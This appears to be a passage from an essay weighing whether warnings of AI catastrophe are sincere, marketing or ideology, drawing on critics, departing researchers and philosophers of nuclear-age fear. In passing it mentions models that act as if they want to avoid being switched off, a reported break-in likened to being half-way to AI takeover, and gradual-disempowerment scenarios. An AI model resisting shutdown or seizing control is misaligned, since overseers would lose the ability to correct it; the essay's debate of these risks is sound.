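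The paper's history of these ideologies is partly sound. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The causal claim needs different evidence, such as a comparison showing that companies whose leaders hold these views build more harmful systems than other companies do. Some harmful systems can be explained without these views. Amazon's recruiting tool, for example, marked down women's applications because its engineers trained it on the company's old hiring records. Globaia's summary of the paper adds that many people working on AI are unaware of these ideologies' influence on their field. If so, the influence has to come through the people who set the goals and provide the money.

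A forecast also isn't false just because the ideas behind it have a bad history. The bundle includes both Kurzweil, who looks forward to superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to forbid it, so belonging to it can't explain the policy either of them favours. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. That is good advice whatever Huxley believed, and it would rule out the race that Coxon resigned over.

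### The charge of marketing

The most common accusation is that AI companies benefit from talk of doom because they need enormous sums, and investors will pay more for a technology that seems powerful enough to kill everyone. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, remarks that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. The usual name for this is "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Andreessen made a similar accusation, comparing people who sincerely fear AI to Baptists who supported Prohibition, and the companies to bootleggers who profited from it. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he expected the bootleggers to win by getting regulations that shut out competitors. Andreessen's own firm invests in AI start-ups, which would be among those shut out.

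Serazio concedes that a warning can be both true and an advertisement, so the charge of hype gives no reason to think the warning is false. His research points away from the charge. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If warnings of extinction helped sell AI, one might expect commercials to use them, though investors are a different audience.

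The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), dismiss *AI 2027* as elaborate science fiction built on "TESCREAL nonsense" in the podcast episode *AGI* (Bender and Hanna, 2025). They base their charge on the claim that AI, as Bender told KQED, "doesn't do what it's being sold to do". Warnings about AI's power would be absurd if that were true, but it is a poor description of systems that often finish a skilled programmer's day of work. Bender (2026) also observes that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, since John McCarthy and his colleagues chose it for a grant proposal in 1955, but a name invented to win a grant can still come to describe something real.

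*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) has the most developed theory of hype. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which promises a product soon and so soon disappoints people, from "deep hype", which promises a transformed civilisation at some undefined date. Such a promise is nearly impossible to check, which sustains funding. The paper's best evidence is that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system that could earn at least $100 billion in profits, and that Altman has a second venture, Worldcoin, which offers identity checks for the world OpenAI is helping to create.

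Evidence for the theory would be dates that forecasters can push back without consequences and claims too vague to be proved wrong. Some of Belsunces Gonçalves's own examples are easier to disprove than that. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave an even chance of AGI by 2028, which people will be able to check in two years. Hubinger's 10 per cent fits the theory better, since he named no earlier stage at which it could be proved wrong. But he also admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which is a statement about the present and an odd thing to volunteer if he were trying to promote the company.

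In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour combines the marketing charge with an argument that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He grants that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, but thinks that when researchers say a model "wants" to avoid being switched off, they are describing a regularity in its output and then mistaking the description for a cause. He may be right that models have no inner life, but the warning requires only that a system keep acting effectively as if it had a goal, as Deep Blue did when it beat Garry Kasparov without having any desires.

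Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that people told to choose between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Hoes and Gilardi looked for that kind of distraction in readers and did not find it.

### People who leave

If warnings were only marketing, people should stop making them once they have nothing to sell. Coxon left Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares, which would have vested at six. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he still owns shares in OpenAI. He would therefore gain if talk of doom raised valuations, but lose if governments took his warning seriously enough to slow OpenAI down.

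Other departures are mixed evidence. Hinton was 75 when he left Google and has no product to promote. Sharma said he might study poetry. But Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in the same month, founded another AI company, so both stayed in the industry. Futrelle (2026) reports in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that two more researchers left Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September to join METR, which has no AI systems to sell.

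Commercial interest can't explain where the belief came from, because Good wrote in 1965 and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded. But commercial interest may explain why companies tolerate such warnings from their staff, and why people who accept the risk keep building AI, since each can say that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first.

Selection bias is a more serious worry than dishonesty. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to join an AI company, so agreement among its employees is weaker evidence than it looks. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Senior employees may know more, or unconcerned employees may have been less likely to stay.

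The accusers also disagree about the motive. Serazio says it is money, while Newport says the companies are "acting outside market interest" because of an ideology. An economist could test Serazio's explanation by checking whether an AI company's valuation rises or falls after its staff predict the end of the world.

### Making a catastrophe vivid

Some philosophers of the nuclear age argued that calmly quoting the odds is the wrong way to talk about a real danger. Günther Anders, a German philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, held in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. For example, a crew can kill a hundred thousand people by destroying a city, but nobody can mourn that many. He thought people of his time feared too little and that frightening them was a duty.

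Anders illustrated this by rewriting the story of Noah. In his version the neighbours have ignored every warning, so Noah dresses in mourning and goes out into the street. People ask who has died. He tells them that they have, and when they ask when it happened, he says "tomorrow". That evening a carpenter comes to help Noah build the ark, so that his prediction will not come true.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that fear can teach people what they value, because they learn it by imagining its loss. He thought they therefore have a duty to imagine the distant effects of their technology and to let what they imagine affect them. Where humanity's existence is at stake, he wanted people to give a prophecy of doom more weight than a prophecy of bliss. Price's low bar for taking disasters seriously closely resembles this rule.

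The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought that people often know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe it. In a 2002 book he recommended "enlightened doomsaying", which means treating the catastrophe as already fixed in the future and acting to prevent it. This sounds contradictory, because if people succeed, the future they treated as fixed never arrives. Dupuy answered that some real possibility of disaster has to remain, as near misses kept nuclear war believable during the Cold War.

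The gap that Anders described is easy to find in writing about AI. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, a writer who has come to accept a real chance of extinction reports feeling "blank in the face of a flat, enormous possibility". Wennerberg, as a member of the audience, sees the same gap in Hubinger's post, which to him had the tone of a "fun little factoid". He thinks most people who believed in such odds would be out of their minds with fear, and he believes the researchers' composure is one reason the public doubts that they mean what they say.

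However, the case for describing a disaster vividly does not justify presenting it as certain. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can honestly describe the disaster in detail, but can't honestly announce it as fate. Dupuy's method comes close to requiring them to announce it that way.

Vivid warnings may also fail to produce action. Gloomy messages about the climate, for example, increased sharing without increasing effort. Wennerberg suspects that people partly enjoy the idea of the apocalypse because it is exciting to imagine fighting an army of machines. Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, similarly finds a faith in technology beneath the fear.

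Real incidents may persuade people of the danger better than imagined ones. Futrelle bases his case for strict regulation on the summer's break-ins, which he compares to the first cockroaches in a flat. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and felt that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Gilman repeats a bleaker view that the computer scientist Stuart Russell heard from the unnamed head of an AI company. This executive thought that governments would not act before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that such a disaster was the best outcome available. Anders hoped that imagining a disaster could move people to act before one happened.

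### When a warning works

If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the result looks the same as if there had never been any danger. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is furious. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it deeply unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out less badly than they warned, because their warnings may have prevented the worst.

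A careful observer can avoid part of the injustice of discrediting someone whose warning was heeded. Suppose a warning is as likely to be sound as baseless. If it is sound, disaster follows half the time when people ignore it and 5 per cent of the time when they act on it. If it is baseless, disaster never follows. When people ignore the warning and nothing happens, the chance that it was sound falls from 50 to 33 per cent. When they act on it and nothing happens, the chance falls only to 49 per cent. The absence of disaster after people act is therefore almost no evidence against the warning, and the warner loses credibility mainly with people who forget that anyone acted.

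This defence is open to abuse because every failed prophet can use it. Dorothy Martin's followers believed that their own light had persuaded God to call off the flood. Ehrlich could not fairly use it, since the new crop varieties that fed Asia were already spreading when he made his prediction. Anyone who wants to use this defence should say in advance which measures would avert the disaster and how, so that others can check whether those measures worked.

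The ozone layer is a good example of such a check. After governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, scientists kept measuring those chemicals in the atmosphere, and in 2018 they detected illegal new emissions. The millennium bug is a less clear case. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting computers that might have misread the year 2000, and very little went wrong. But little went wrong in countries that had spent much less, either because the danger was exaggerated or because they used software that others had already repaired.

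If governments slow AI down and no catastrophe follows, people will probably argue about whether the danger was ever real, as they did after the millennium bug, unless somebody keeps good records of near misses. METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack is a start. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that Coxon and Hubinger offered no evidence, and says that there is none for recursive self-improvement. The second claim goes too far, because AI already does a growing share of AI research, although nobody has shown that the process sustains itself. The title also suits a sceptic poorly. In the fable the wolf does come, and the villagers lose their sheep because they relied on the boy's record and did not go and look.

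### The expectation as a cause

Warnings and sales pitches both change what people expect, and expectations have effects of their own. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a technological singularity, a threshold in the development of AI, from a social singularity, a break in social life caused by people's belief that the threshold is near. He builds on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers expect a financially sound bank to fail, they all withdraw their money and it does fail.

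Jedlička criticises scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence to AI without any sudden takeover. He objects that the people in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without resisting, and that feedback only makes matters worse. Real people, he argues, interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist. His argument therefore allows that expecting a disaster could prevent it as well as cause it.

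The reaction to Coxon shows both on a small scale. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty, although no AI system had gained any new ability that week. When companies expect a rival to reach superintelligence first, they buy more chips and hire more staff, which speeds up the progress they are worried about.

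The comparison with a bank has limits, because belief alone can ruin a bank but can't make software improve itself if the returns to research are too low. The term "social singularity" also needs some threshold, or it would apply to any heated year in politics. But a forecast would not have to be true to cause a large disruption of this kind. A reader commenting on Newport's article asked why China or Russia, if it believed that the United States was about to dominate the world or destroy it, would not launch its nuclear weapons first. A government could make that decision even if nobody was ever going to build the superintelligence it feared.
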